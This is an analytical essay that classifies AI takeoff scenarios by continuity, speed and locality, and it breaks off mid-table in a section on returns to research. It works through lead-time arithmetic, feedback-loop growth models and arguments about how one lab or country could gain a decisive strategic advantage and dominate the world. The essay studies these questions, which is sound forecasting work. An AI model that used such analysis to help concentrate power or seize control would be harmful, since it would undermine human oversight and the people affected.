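# Combining the continuity, speed and locality of AI takeoff into scenario types

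## Continuity, speed and locality, and their eight combinations

An AI takeoff is the transition from machines that can do nearly all the work of human researchers to machines far beyond human research ability. Research is a natural starting point because it produces better AI. Once machines can do this research, each generation can help build the next, and progress may speed up. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965, and people have disagreed since then about how it would unfold.

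Many disagreements about AI takeoff concern its continuity, speed or locality. Continuity is about whether progress follows its existing trend or jumps ahead of it. Speed is how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time. Locality is about whether one project ends up ahead of all the others combined or many projects advance more or less side by side. A takeoff can be continuous or discontinuous, fast or slow, and local or global, which makes eight combinations, though they may not all be possible. The three dimensions are distinct, but much of the writing on takeoff conflates them.

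### How "slow" and "fast" came to cover all three

Writers have used "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" for all three dimensions, although the words suggest a difference in duration. This is largely because the best-known early picture of a takeoff was discontinuous, fast and local, and people tended to call any view that rejected any part of it "slow".

The picture comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 under the name "foom". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's later description of it from his book *The Age of Em*. In this scenario, a single AI system and a small supporting team begin with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They find a big innovation in software architecture, apply it to the system, and quickly pull away from the rest of the world. Hanson objects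 mainly to the idea that a single system would do this. He sees intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, each of which needs its own improvements, and he doubts that one small project could improve them all faster than a world of competitors who sell and copy what they find. He does not object to speed, and has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months, though his view was still called "slow" takeoff.

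In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human level to one vastly more capable than humanity's combined intellect. A fast takeoff would last minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's notes on the chapter, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one. Takeoff speed affects locality through lead time, which is how long the second project needs to reach the level the first has now. Bostrom compared the gaps between rival AI projects to the gaps between countries in building nuclear weapons and rockets, and a takeoff of a few days would be over before the runner-up had begun its own.

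The AI researcher Paul Christiano later gave "fast" and "slow" another meaning. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens by contrasting a "fast" breakthrough within a small group with a continuous, distributed acceleration, a contrast that combines all three dimensions. It then gives a more precise test based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves growth far above 3 percent.

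His test measures how abruptly growth accelerates, not how long the change takes. The research group AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists only two apparent cases. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming, and again between 4000 and 3000 BC, though the records for the earlier period are sparse. The earlier doubling took six thousand years, but it still counts as faster than "slow" under this test.

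The test also doesn't reliably pick out smooth progress in the technology itself. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but remain a small part of the economy until just before it transforms everything. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of world output and has been quadrupling every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent a year. The first one-year doubling of world output begins a little under three years later. Output has grown by only about two thirds in the four years before then, so the takeoff fails Christiano's criterion for "slow" even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

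By 2020 the vocabulary had become so confusing that Matthew Barnett compiled a list of about a dozen definitions in use. Tobias Baumann's "soft takeoff" was about how quickly the share of economic activity due to autonomous AI would rise. Eric Drexler expected many separate AI services instead of one general system, with improvement coming from research around the world rather than from a single machine. Kaj Sotala distinguished "individual" from "collective" takeoffs, which is roughly the same distinction as locality. Barnett's own "continuous takeoff" concerned departures from trend. He complained that people would argue for a slow or a fast takeoff and, when he asked what they meant, would give a definition quite different from the one he had assumed.

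In 2024 the forum writer Raemon complained, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, that people were still saying "slow" when they meant "smooth". Raemon argued that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a jumpy one. If AI improves gradually, weaker AI speeds up AI research before strong AI arrives, whereas if the crucial step comes suddenly, hardly anyone uses AI for AI research until late in the day. A commenter added a numerical example. Suppose that superintelligence takes 10^34 computing operations to train, and the first AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10^33. Steady scaling alone would lead from one to the other, and they could arrive a year apart. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than its neighbors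 but skiing down would still be very dangerous.

### Continuity: departure from trend

Continuity depends on how far an advance exceeds what the earlier trend predicted, which can conveniently be measured in years of progress. In an example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new machine then reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal a hundred years of progress at the old pace, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts used ten years as the threshold for a substantial discontinuity. This report adopts that threshold and calls a takeoff jumpy if one step delivers at least ten years of progress as projected from the earlier trend, and smooth otherwise. Under the method of AI Impacts (2019), catching up with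 the trend is not a discontinuity, even if a field stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once.

Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity then depends heavily on how one projects the trend. For the tonnage of the British navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts found eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when it used the usual linear or exponential projections, but none when it used a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising. Here, the projection includes any acceleration already in the trend, because otherwise nearly every fast takeoff would count as discontinuous merely for being fast. However, a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, and if that date is less than ten years away, no jump of any size can amount to ten years of progress. A hyperbolic projection is therefore useful only over the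 period in which the curve could plausibly hold.

Some writers, such as Sammy Martin in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, count a sudden change in the rate of progress as discontinuous, as well as a sudden change in its level. Under the ten-year convention used here, a sudden change in rate is still smooth if no single step carries the field far ahead. For example, if a lab's progress suddenly tripled in speed on the day it handed its research to machines, that would be smooth here but discontinuous by Martin's definition.

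Judging whether progress follows a trend also requires choosing a quantity to measure. A common choice for AI is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the computation counts as much as doubling the number of chips. Tom Davidson used this measure to forecast AI progress in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. His best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can readily do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. Progress across that gap may be smooth, but it could jump if there is a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that a new kind of AI could use at once. If a new method needs only a small fraction of the chips already installed, its owners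 could run a huge number of copies as soon as it works.

### Speed: calendar time

From here on, a "fast" takeoff is one that takes less than about two calendar years, and a "slow" takeoff is one that takes longer. The threshold is an arbitrary convention. It falls in the middle of Bostrom's moderate class, which is too wide to be much help now that so many disputes are about whether takeoff will take months or years. Other people's usage varies enormously. One commenter on Raemon's post observed that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and concluded that forecasters should drop the labels and give a start point, an end point and a number. That is good advice when a forecast supplies the numbers.

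Comparing two published takeoff lengths is close to meaningless without checking their milestones, because the length depends heavily on the start point. Davidson, in Alexander's account, expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. That takeoff lasts three to four years if measured from the 20 percent mark, but closer to one year if measured from when machines can do nearly all research, which is fast by the two-year convention. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes among its milestones the full automation of coding, which might come well before the automation of research as a whole, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

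In *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Vojta Kovarik proposes measuring a takeoff by how much useful AI safety work people can do while it lasts, rather than by clock time. If automated programming makes every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, they could do nearly two years of work at the old rate in one week, and a takeoff of a few weeks might leave decent room to react. This measure may well be closer to what people care about than calendar time, which is cruder but which anyone can check. But nobody knows how much safety work would be enough, as a reader of the proposal objected, and output per researcher could vary widely in a crisis.

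### Locality: share of world capability

A takeoff is local if one project ends it more capable than all others combined, and global if growth spreads so that no project does. This definition is also a convention. A "project" is a company, a government program or any other effort under one direction, so three labs in one country that are together more capable than the rest of the world do not make a takeoff local unless they act as one. Only shares of capability at the end count, so a lab that leads throughout but finishes with a fifth of the total does not make the takeoff local either.

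Having more than half of the world's capability is different from having what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader argued that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it, because outmatching the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano doubted this, noting that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. Conversely, a project might hold most of the world's AI capability but lack a decisive strategic advantage because it still faced states with nuclear weapons.

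For some people, the argument about takeoff speed was really about locality. Another of Raemon's commenters remarked that many explanations of why takeoff speed matters appeal to the concentration of power. If so, it is better to ask about concentration directly than to infer it from speed.

### The eight combinations

One of two guiding examples is an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI is improving AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish several forms of it by what the AI improves. In a software intelligence explosion, all the progress comes from better algorithms and training, while the stock of chips stays fixed. It needs no new factories and could run inside one company's data centers, and Davidson et al. expect it to concentrate power in one company or country. They expect a "full-stack" explosion,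 which also involves chip production, to spread across many countries and industries.

The other guiding example starts from whole brain emulation, the technology behind Hanson's *The Age of Em*. An emulation is a working computer model of a particular human brain, which people could copy and run at different speeds. Any firm with enough computers could employ thousands of emulated workers, so growth would be spread across the economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's suggestion that another transition, to a still faster mode of growth, might plausibly follow within a year or two of the transition to an economy of AI or emulations.

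The table names each combination in the order continuity, speed, locality. The illustrations only show what the labels mean, and some are far less plausible than others.

| Combination | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Smooth, fast, local | **Guiding example:** AI researchers inside one lab improve their own software in many small steps and leave every rival behind within a year. |
| Smooth, fast, global | **Guiding example:** thousands of firms employ brain emulations, and the emulation economy doubles every few months. |
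| Smooth, slow, local | One company turns a modest lead into more revenue and more chips for fifteen years, until it outweighs all its competitors. |
| Smooth, slow, global | AI improves over decades while labs in many countries copy and sell one another's advances. |
| Jumpy, fast, local | A small team finds a missing insight, keeps it secret, and within weeks has a system that outclasses the rest of the world: the original "foom". |
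| Jumpy, fast, global | The missing insight leaks, and everyone who owns a large data center is running it a month later. |
| Jumpy, slow, local | One lab makes a leap worth fifteen years of progress and guards it, then spends a decade building the chips and laboratories to go further. |
| Jumpy, slow, global | A university publishes the same leap, and a decade of factory building follows on several continents. |

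The emulation economy counts as fast because its speed is measured from the point when emulations can already do nearly all research. Hanson also extrapolates from past economic transitions that the next one would take roughly a decade, so someone who timed the whole transition would call it slow. The emulation economy might not be smooth either. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the first good one might come as a leap, especially if a hardware overhang let its owners run millions of copies immediately. The same economy would then be jumpy, fast and global.

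## Conceptual arguments about which combinations are coherent

A combination of continuity, speed and locality might be contradictory by definition, like a smooth takeoff that contains a fifteen-year leap. It might be possible but need a special cause that nobody has much reason to expect in advance. Or it might be possible but unstable, so that a takeoff that starts that way tends to turn into another combination before it ends. People often argue that a combination needs a special cause, or that it wouldn't last, and then treat it as impossible.

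### Checking the dimensions in pairs

The cross-consistency test is a standard way to look for contradictions in a scheme like this. It is part of morphological analysis, a method that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed at Caltech in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes how others have since applied the method to fields from engineering design to policy. The analyst lists the dimensions of a problem and the values each can take, then checks whether each pair of values from different dimensions could occur together. If a pair couldn't, the analyst rules out every combination that contains it.

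Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, separates logical contradictions from empirical ones. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, for example, building only in the largest cities logically contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Preventing earthquakes is logically possible but ruled out empirically, because nobody knows how to do it. Zwicky graded each pair as either possible or impossible, and Ritchey adds a grade for pairs that are possible but far-fetched, which is roughly what needing a special cause means in this report. Ritchey also allows analysts to exclude pairs on ethical grounds. That would be a mistake in a forecast, because an unacceptable takeoff, such as one that gave one company control of the world, could still happen.

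Three dimensions with two values each give twelve pairs of values but only eight combinations, so the test saves no work at this size. By contrast, one of Ritchey's examples needs only 144 checks for 768 combinations. The test is still useful for finding which values conflict. Each pair occurs in two combinations, so if jumpy and slow were incompatible, both the local and the global version of a jumpy, slow takeoff would be ruled out.

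| Pair | Verdict | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and fast | Possible | A trend that is already accelerating steeply |
| Smooth and slow | Possible | Nothing special |
| Jumpy and fast | Possible | A leap that covers most of the distance, or much faster research after it |
| Jumpy and slow | Needs a special cause | Something that holds progress back after the leap |
| Fast and local | Possible | A lead worth several doublings of capability |
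| Fast and global | Possible | Close rivals, or copying that keeps pace with research |
| Slow and local | Needs a special cause | A lead that lasts for years, or grows |
| Slow and global | Possible | Nothing special |
| Smooth and local | Possible, sometimes unstable | A head start that compounds |
| Smooth and global | Possible, sometimes unstable | Rivals that stay close together |
| Jumpy and local | Possible | A leap that others cannot copy in time |
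| Jumpy and global | Possible | A leap that others copy quickly |

None of the twelve pairs is contradictory, so all eight combinations remain. Ritchey reports that most models keep only 1 to 10 percent of their combinations, but that models of the long-term future often exclude very little, because it is hard to be confident about what can't happen.

### Continuity and speed

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Suppose that AI capability doubles in eight months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take just under sixteen months. That is fast, but if doubling times were already halving before the takeoff began, the takeoff follows the existing trend and is smooth. In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, niplav (2024) similarly considers Davidson's three-year forecast quite fast but not very discontinuous.

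A jump can also be followed by years of ordinary progress. Suppose that AI has been improving by one unit a year and that the takeoff covers 20 units. At the start, a lab makes a discovery worth ten units. If progress then returns to one unit a year, the remaining ten units take ten years. The takeoff is discontinuous because the jump equaled ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and slow because the takeoff lasted ten years.

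The weak point in this example is the return to one unit a year. The leap made machines much better at research, which produces the remaining units. If progress averaged more than five units a year after the leap, the takeoff would be over in less than two years and count as fast. A jumpy, slow takeoff therefore needs a bottleneck that better research ability doesn't quickly remove, such as a shortage of chips, the time it takes to build factories, or experiments that can't be hurried. The combination should seem fairly natural to someone who thinks such bottlenecks dominate AI progress, but strange to someone who thinks the main shortage is of good researchers.

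The definitions also restrict what a jumpy, fast takeoff can look like. If the trend is steep enough to finish the takeoff in eighteen months, a leap worth ten years of that trend would be larger than the whole takeoff. The more natural case is a slow trend interrupted by a very large leap. In the example above, a leap of 19 units would leave one unit for the trend to cover, so the takeoff would last a year.

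### Speed and locality

Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff favors a single winner rests on lead time. Suppose two projects follow the same capability curve, one L months behind the other, and capability doubles every d months. The leader is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lead, it is 1.19 times as capable if capability doubles every twelve months, 2 times if it doubles every three months, and 64 times if it doubles every half month. In Bostrom's extreme case, the whole takeoff is shorter than the lead.

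The advantage also grows if doublings get faster along the way. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with economies whose growth rate rises in proportion to their size, so that output at time t is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If k is 0.1 per year and the two economies start at 1.1 and 1, they reach 110 and 10 after nine years. The larger economy started 10 percent ahead and is now eleven times the size of the smaller one, although the smaller one was about eleven months behind the whole time. With ordinary exponential growth, both would have grown at the same rate and the lead would still be 10 percent.

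For a takeoff to be local, the leader has to be more capable than all its rivals combined, not just far ahead of each one. If four equal rivals all trail by three months, and their capabilities simply add up, the leader must be more than four times as capable as each. That requires a doubling time shorter than a month and a half. A takeoff with ten doublings in twenty months is fast, but its doubling time is two months, so a three-month lead makes the leader only 2.8 times as capable as each rival, and the takeoff is global. With a doubling time of a year, the leader would need to be more than two years ahead of the same four rivals. A slow, local takeoff therefore needs an unusually long lead or some way of lengthening the lead.

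Outcompeting the rest of the world is much harder for a small project. In a contribution to Katja Grace's notes, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to do it. That is a little over thirteen doublings, so a three-month lead would be enough only if the team's productivity doubled about once a week.

All this arithmetic assumes that the lead time stays fixed while progress speeds up, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo changed his mind about whether it would. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even if AI progress were gradual and widespread. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. He imagined the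 Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. If progress during the takeoff is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years might be just as decisive. Leads of that length are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought that a project could keep its lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones.

He later decided the argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers ten a year, the rival is three years behind. If the rival discovers 100 a year, it is less than four months behind. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate,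 but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

The leader's advantage depends heavily on whether its lead time shrinks as progress speeds up. Suppose progress becomes 24 times as fast, so the doubling time falls from twelve months to half a month. If the lead stays at three months, the advantage rises from a factor of 1.19 to a factor of 64. If the lead shrinks in proportion, to about four days, the advantage stays at 1.19. So anyone who infers a local takeoff from a fast one needs to explain why the leader's progress would be mostly its own.

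One possible explanation is that secrets would leak no faster than they do now. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. If research speeds up a hundredfold while spies and disgruntled employees work at their usual speed, leaks matter less. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* went further and argued that leaks would become rarer in absolute terms, because AI would replace the people who now know the secrets.

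Rivals can copy the leader without spies, however. Forethought points out that when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of any AI they can buy access to, and take apart any robot or chip they can get. How fast they copy depends on their own AI. Human engineers would take as long as they do today, which might be too slow to keep up if the leader is moving a hundred times faster. Engineers with AI only slightly worse than the leader's might copy nearly as fast as the leader invents.

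The leader also has strong reasons to trade. Its AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside its control. Forethought describes American AI telling German workers how to build new robots with existing German machines, which would put the robots and the knowledge of how to make them in Germany. A leader that refused such deals would lose revenue to competitors that accepted them. It would also depend on suppliers that its rivals also use, such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing advanced chips. Replacing ASML would mean redoing decades of work, and in the meantime ASML could sell to the follower.

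Trade and imitation might narrow some gaps and leave others open. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay about a RAND study of the same name, uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. More efficient methods can let a follower catch up in AI capability, but it may still have fewer data centers and use AI less across its economy. These gaps matter for locality because a project's capability depends on both how many copies of its AI it can run and how good each copy is.

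### Continuity and locality

A leap gives a project a lead only until rivals can copy it. A project that makes a ten-year leap is ten years ahead of the old trend, but if the leap is an idea that a rival could learn and use within a month, the project's lead is one month. Bostrom thought that even a rival watching closely might need months to change its approach. One reader of Katja Grace's notes asked why a rival with access to the leader's code wouldn't just run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology wouldn't win, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers.

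Checking values only in pairs can miss how demanding all three are together. A takeoff can be both jumpy and local if the project keeps its secret until the takeoff ends. That could be a few weeks if the takeoff is fast, but it is more than two years if the takeoff is slow, unless the project uses that time to build a lead in chips and factories that no longer depends on the secret.

Smooth progress does not imply a global takeoff, because continuity affects locality only through lead time, and one project may already have a lead when a smooth takeoff begins. People often make this inference anyway. Kokotajlo responds to a version which holds that growth will be spread among many projects, because jumps are rare and no project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Ritchey warns analysts about this kind of inference, because treating two dimensions as directly connected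 when they are related only through a third factor rules out combinations that are possible.

Kokotajlo also argued that a leader doesn't have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Suppose ten projects all use the same public research. Each year the leader makes 12 secret discoveries, and each of the others makes ten. The other nine make 90 between them, but none can use another's, so the leader pulls ahead of each. This argument is better as a reply to the objection to a decisive strategic advantage than as a case for a local takeoff. The leader has more ideas than any other project, but it could easily be less capable than the other nine combined, and the takeoff is global unless the lead compounds.

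### Combinations that may not last

People usually associate decisive strategic advantage with a sudden takeoff, as Sotala (2016) describes in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. In Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Issa Rice suspects that having this advantage without a discontinuity is unstable, because a project that could dominate the world without a large lead in AI could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards.

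Rice uses "discontinuity" to mean that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined, which makes the takeoff both jumpy and local. The ten-year definition of a jump offers another way to test the objection. Suppose the leader uses its advantage to seize every other project's computers, and that capability is proportional to computing power and has been doubling every year. If the leader has half of the world's computing power, seizing the rest can at most double its capability, which equals one year of progress and is too little to count as a jump. But if it has a thousandth of the world's computing power, and could dominate by, say, disabling other countries' weapons, seizing the rest would multiply its capability by a thousand. That is about ten doublings, or ten years of progress, which just qualifies as a jump.

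So Rice's objection is much stronger against a small project that could overpower the world than against one that already outweighs it. Even a small project might not cause a jump. Kokotajlo points out that whoever has a decisive strategic advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail. Putting the captured computers to work could also take years, in which case the gain would arrive gradually. And if capability had been doubling every month instead of every year, the same thousandfold gain would equal only ten months of progress, and the takeoff would stay smooth.

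A smooth lead may also be unstable because rivals can see it coming. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers a case where everyone expects the United States to reach superintelligence three months before China. China would then have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something drastic, such as attacking American data centers. An attack might let China catch up, or it might stop the takeoff altogether. A leap made in secret gives rivals no warning, so in this respect a jumpy, fast, local takeoff may be more stable than a smooth, fast, local one.

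Global takeoffs can be unstable too. Suppose three labs each have 30 percent of the world's AI capability and everyone else shares the remaining 10 percent. No lab has more than all others combined, so the takeoff counts as global, just as it would if a thousand labs each had 0.1 percent. But if two of the three labs merge, they have 60 percent and the takeoff becomes local without any change in the technology. Compounding growth, as in the example of the two economies, could also give one lab more than half. A few near-equal labs are therefore an intermediate case, and calling it global obscures how easily it could become local. In his later review, Kokotajlo guessed that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

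Governments might deliberately move a takeoff from one combination to another. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If machines could do nearly all research by 2030, the delay would make the takeoff slow, stretching it to at least ten years even if it would otherwise have taken one year. It could also change the takeoff's locality, since a three-month lead gives very little advantage when capability doubles only once a year. Ritchey's version of the cross-consistency test has a label for cases like this, which are possible but depend on a decision by someone in charge.

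Progress before the takeoff also matters. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes AI that improves gradually until it is somewhat below human-level general intelligence, then crosses a threshold and improves explosively. If takeoff is measured from the point when machines can do nearly all research, this might simply be a fast takeoff preceded by gradual progress. But it would start in a different world from the one Yudkowsky originally pictured. Drexler, whom Rice quotes, expects any fast takeoff to begin when a slow one is already well advanced. The runners-up would then have AI almost as good as the leader's, and might be able to defend themselves until they reached the leader's current level.

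### Labs, countries and blocs

The same distribution of AI capability can be local or global depending on what counts as a single project. Suppose that three American labs each have 20 percent of the world's capability, a Chinese lab has 25 percent, and the rest of the world has 15 percent. No lab has a majority, but the United States has 60 percent. If a project is an effort under one direction, the distribution is clearly global when the three American labs are fierce competitors and clearly local when the government has nationalized them. The answer is much less clear if the government only approves their largest training runs and decides which foreigners they may sell to. Ritchey calls the cross-consistency test a "garbage detector" because it exposes vague concepts, and this case shows that "one direction" is vague.

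Some disagreements about locality come from people using different units. Christiano, whom many people cite against a decisive strategic advantage, told Kokotajlo that it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. His doubts were about smaller entities such as corporations. *The Free World Must Prevail* treats a whole coalition as the unit, and compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the advantage of the American-led forces in the Gulf War, who lost 292 people while killing at least 20,000 Iraqi soldiers. Kokotajlo counts a successful coalition as another project, since only a few people would control even a broad coalition's AI. He thinks the term "project" fits the world economy much less well, because almost everyone is part of it. He also notes that small entities often gain control of large ones, so a company that could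 never defeat the United States might still take over its government through lobbying and other means.

Trade makes it harder still to treat a country as a separate unit. Forethought argues that countries that trade extensively grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it, at least if they had the same AI. To outgrow the rest of the world alone, a country would need to start with more than half of world output and stop its technology from spreading. Forethought thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort against the interests of the country's own companies, which could profit from selling abroad. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could meet the size requirement today.

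But a bloc that outgrows everyone else might not hold together. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought suggests that a common ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

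Finally, the AI might not belong to one unit. Katja Grace points out that copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity while different people control different copies, as she says usually happens with new technologies. If customers all over the world decide what their copies do, the takeoff is global, even though one company made them all. The takeoff would be local if the company could take the copies back and use them itself.

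## Growth models of a smooth, fast takeoff inside one lab

One lab could leave its rivals behind within two years, without any sudden leap, through a software feedback loop, in which its AI keeps improving the software it runs on. Suppose the lab's AI systems can do all of its research. They propose changes to the training method, write the code, run small experiments and keep whatever works. After some months, the lab trains a new model using these changes. The new model is a better researcher, or does equally good research with less computing power, so the same chips can run better or more AI researchers, which then look for further improvements.

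Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers can find each improvement only once and tend to find the easy ones first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reviews past efficiency gains and concludes that the loop could overcome these diminishing returns. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model already included the loop, but in that model bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms all raised effective compute at once, while AI took over a rising share of the work. Together these causes produced a takeoff of roughly three years, and later work has tried to separate them.

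### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues separate a software loop from two loops that involve chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and ASML, and the better chips then run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories, power supply and mines they require. They expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and the labs can watch their own workflows and generate their own training data. They expect chip technology to come second, because chip researchers often pass on their skills from master to apprentice and have to test their ideas on physical hardware. They expect chip production to come last, because it needs advanced robots.

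Later loops would add to earlier ones, giving three kinds of intelligence explosion. The room for growth is measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute.

| Explosion | What AI automates | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
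| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 75% | About 18 |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and all the labor of making chips | Years to build new factories | About 90% | About 23 |

These probabilities are rough judgments that leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They depend on whether doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output. For software, the evidence is evenly balanced. The evidence is stronger for chips. Each doubling of all the resources spent on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, though the figure for thinking work alone would be lower. The case is strongest for production, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if the robots also improve at all, output more than doubles.

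The estimates of room for growth are even rougher. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top humans takes 10^29 computing operations to train, whereas a human brain learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude, and they guess that another seven are possible. If capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has recently, these twelve would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chip technology would add about two such jumps, and expanding chip production on Earth about two more.

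They describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, so a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and only later becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls, and further progress must wait for chips and factories. In the rapid one, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens delays in the chip industry so much that progress never noticeably slows.

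Only the rapid scenario is clearly a smooth, fast takeoff that one lab could complete alone. The gradual scenario is slow and involves too many companies and countries to stay inside one lab. The bumpy scenario is hard to classify because the three orders of magnitude before its stall equal only about one jump between GPT generations. If one such jump is enough to take machines from matching human researchers to far surpassing them, the takeoff is fast and ends before the stall. Otherwise, the takeoff is probably slow, because its second half can't happen until factories are built.

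### The returns to research and the length of the takeoff

Whether software progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of progress adds more than enough research input to produce the next, and slows down if r is below 1. Davidson and colleagues use Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

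A simple series, which is this report's own simplification and not a published forecast, converts these numbers into months. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but by then the lab's chips can do twice as much research in a month. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so the first three take 3, 2.7 and 2.4 months. However many doublings there are, they take at most about 27 months in total. With r at 3.6, the limit is about 8 months. With r at 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so the fourth takes more than five years.

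No real lab would finish an infinite series. Twelve orders of magnitude is about forty doublings, and with r at 1.2 the fortieth doubling would take about a day, which is roughly the fastest pace that Davidson and colleagues find conceivable. A takeoff might also end much sooner, for example after ten doublings, which would be a thousandfold gain and take 19 months.

All of these curves are smooth. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress would have to multiply effective compute by ten billion in one step, which is most of the twelve orders of magnitude.

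Most published estimates of r are fairly close to 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collected several and added a new one. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the simplified series to each central estimate, again with a first doubling of three months.

| What researchers measured | r (range) | Months to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
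| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 62 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 25 |
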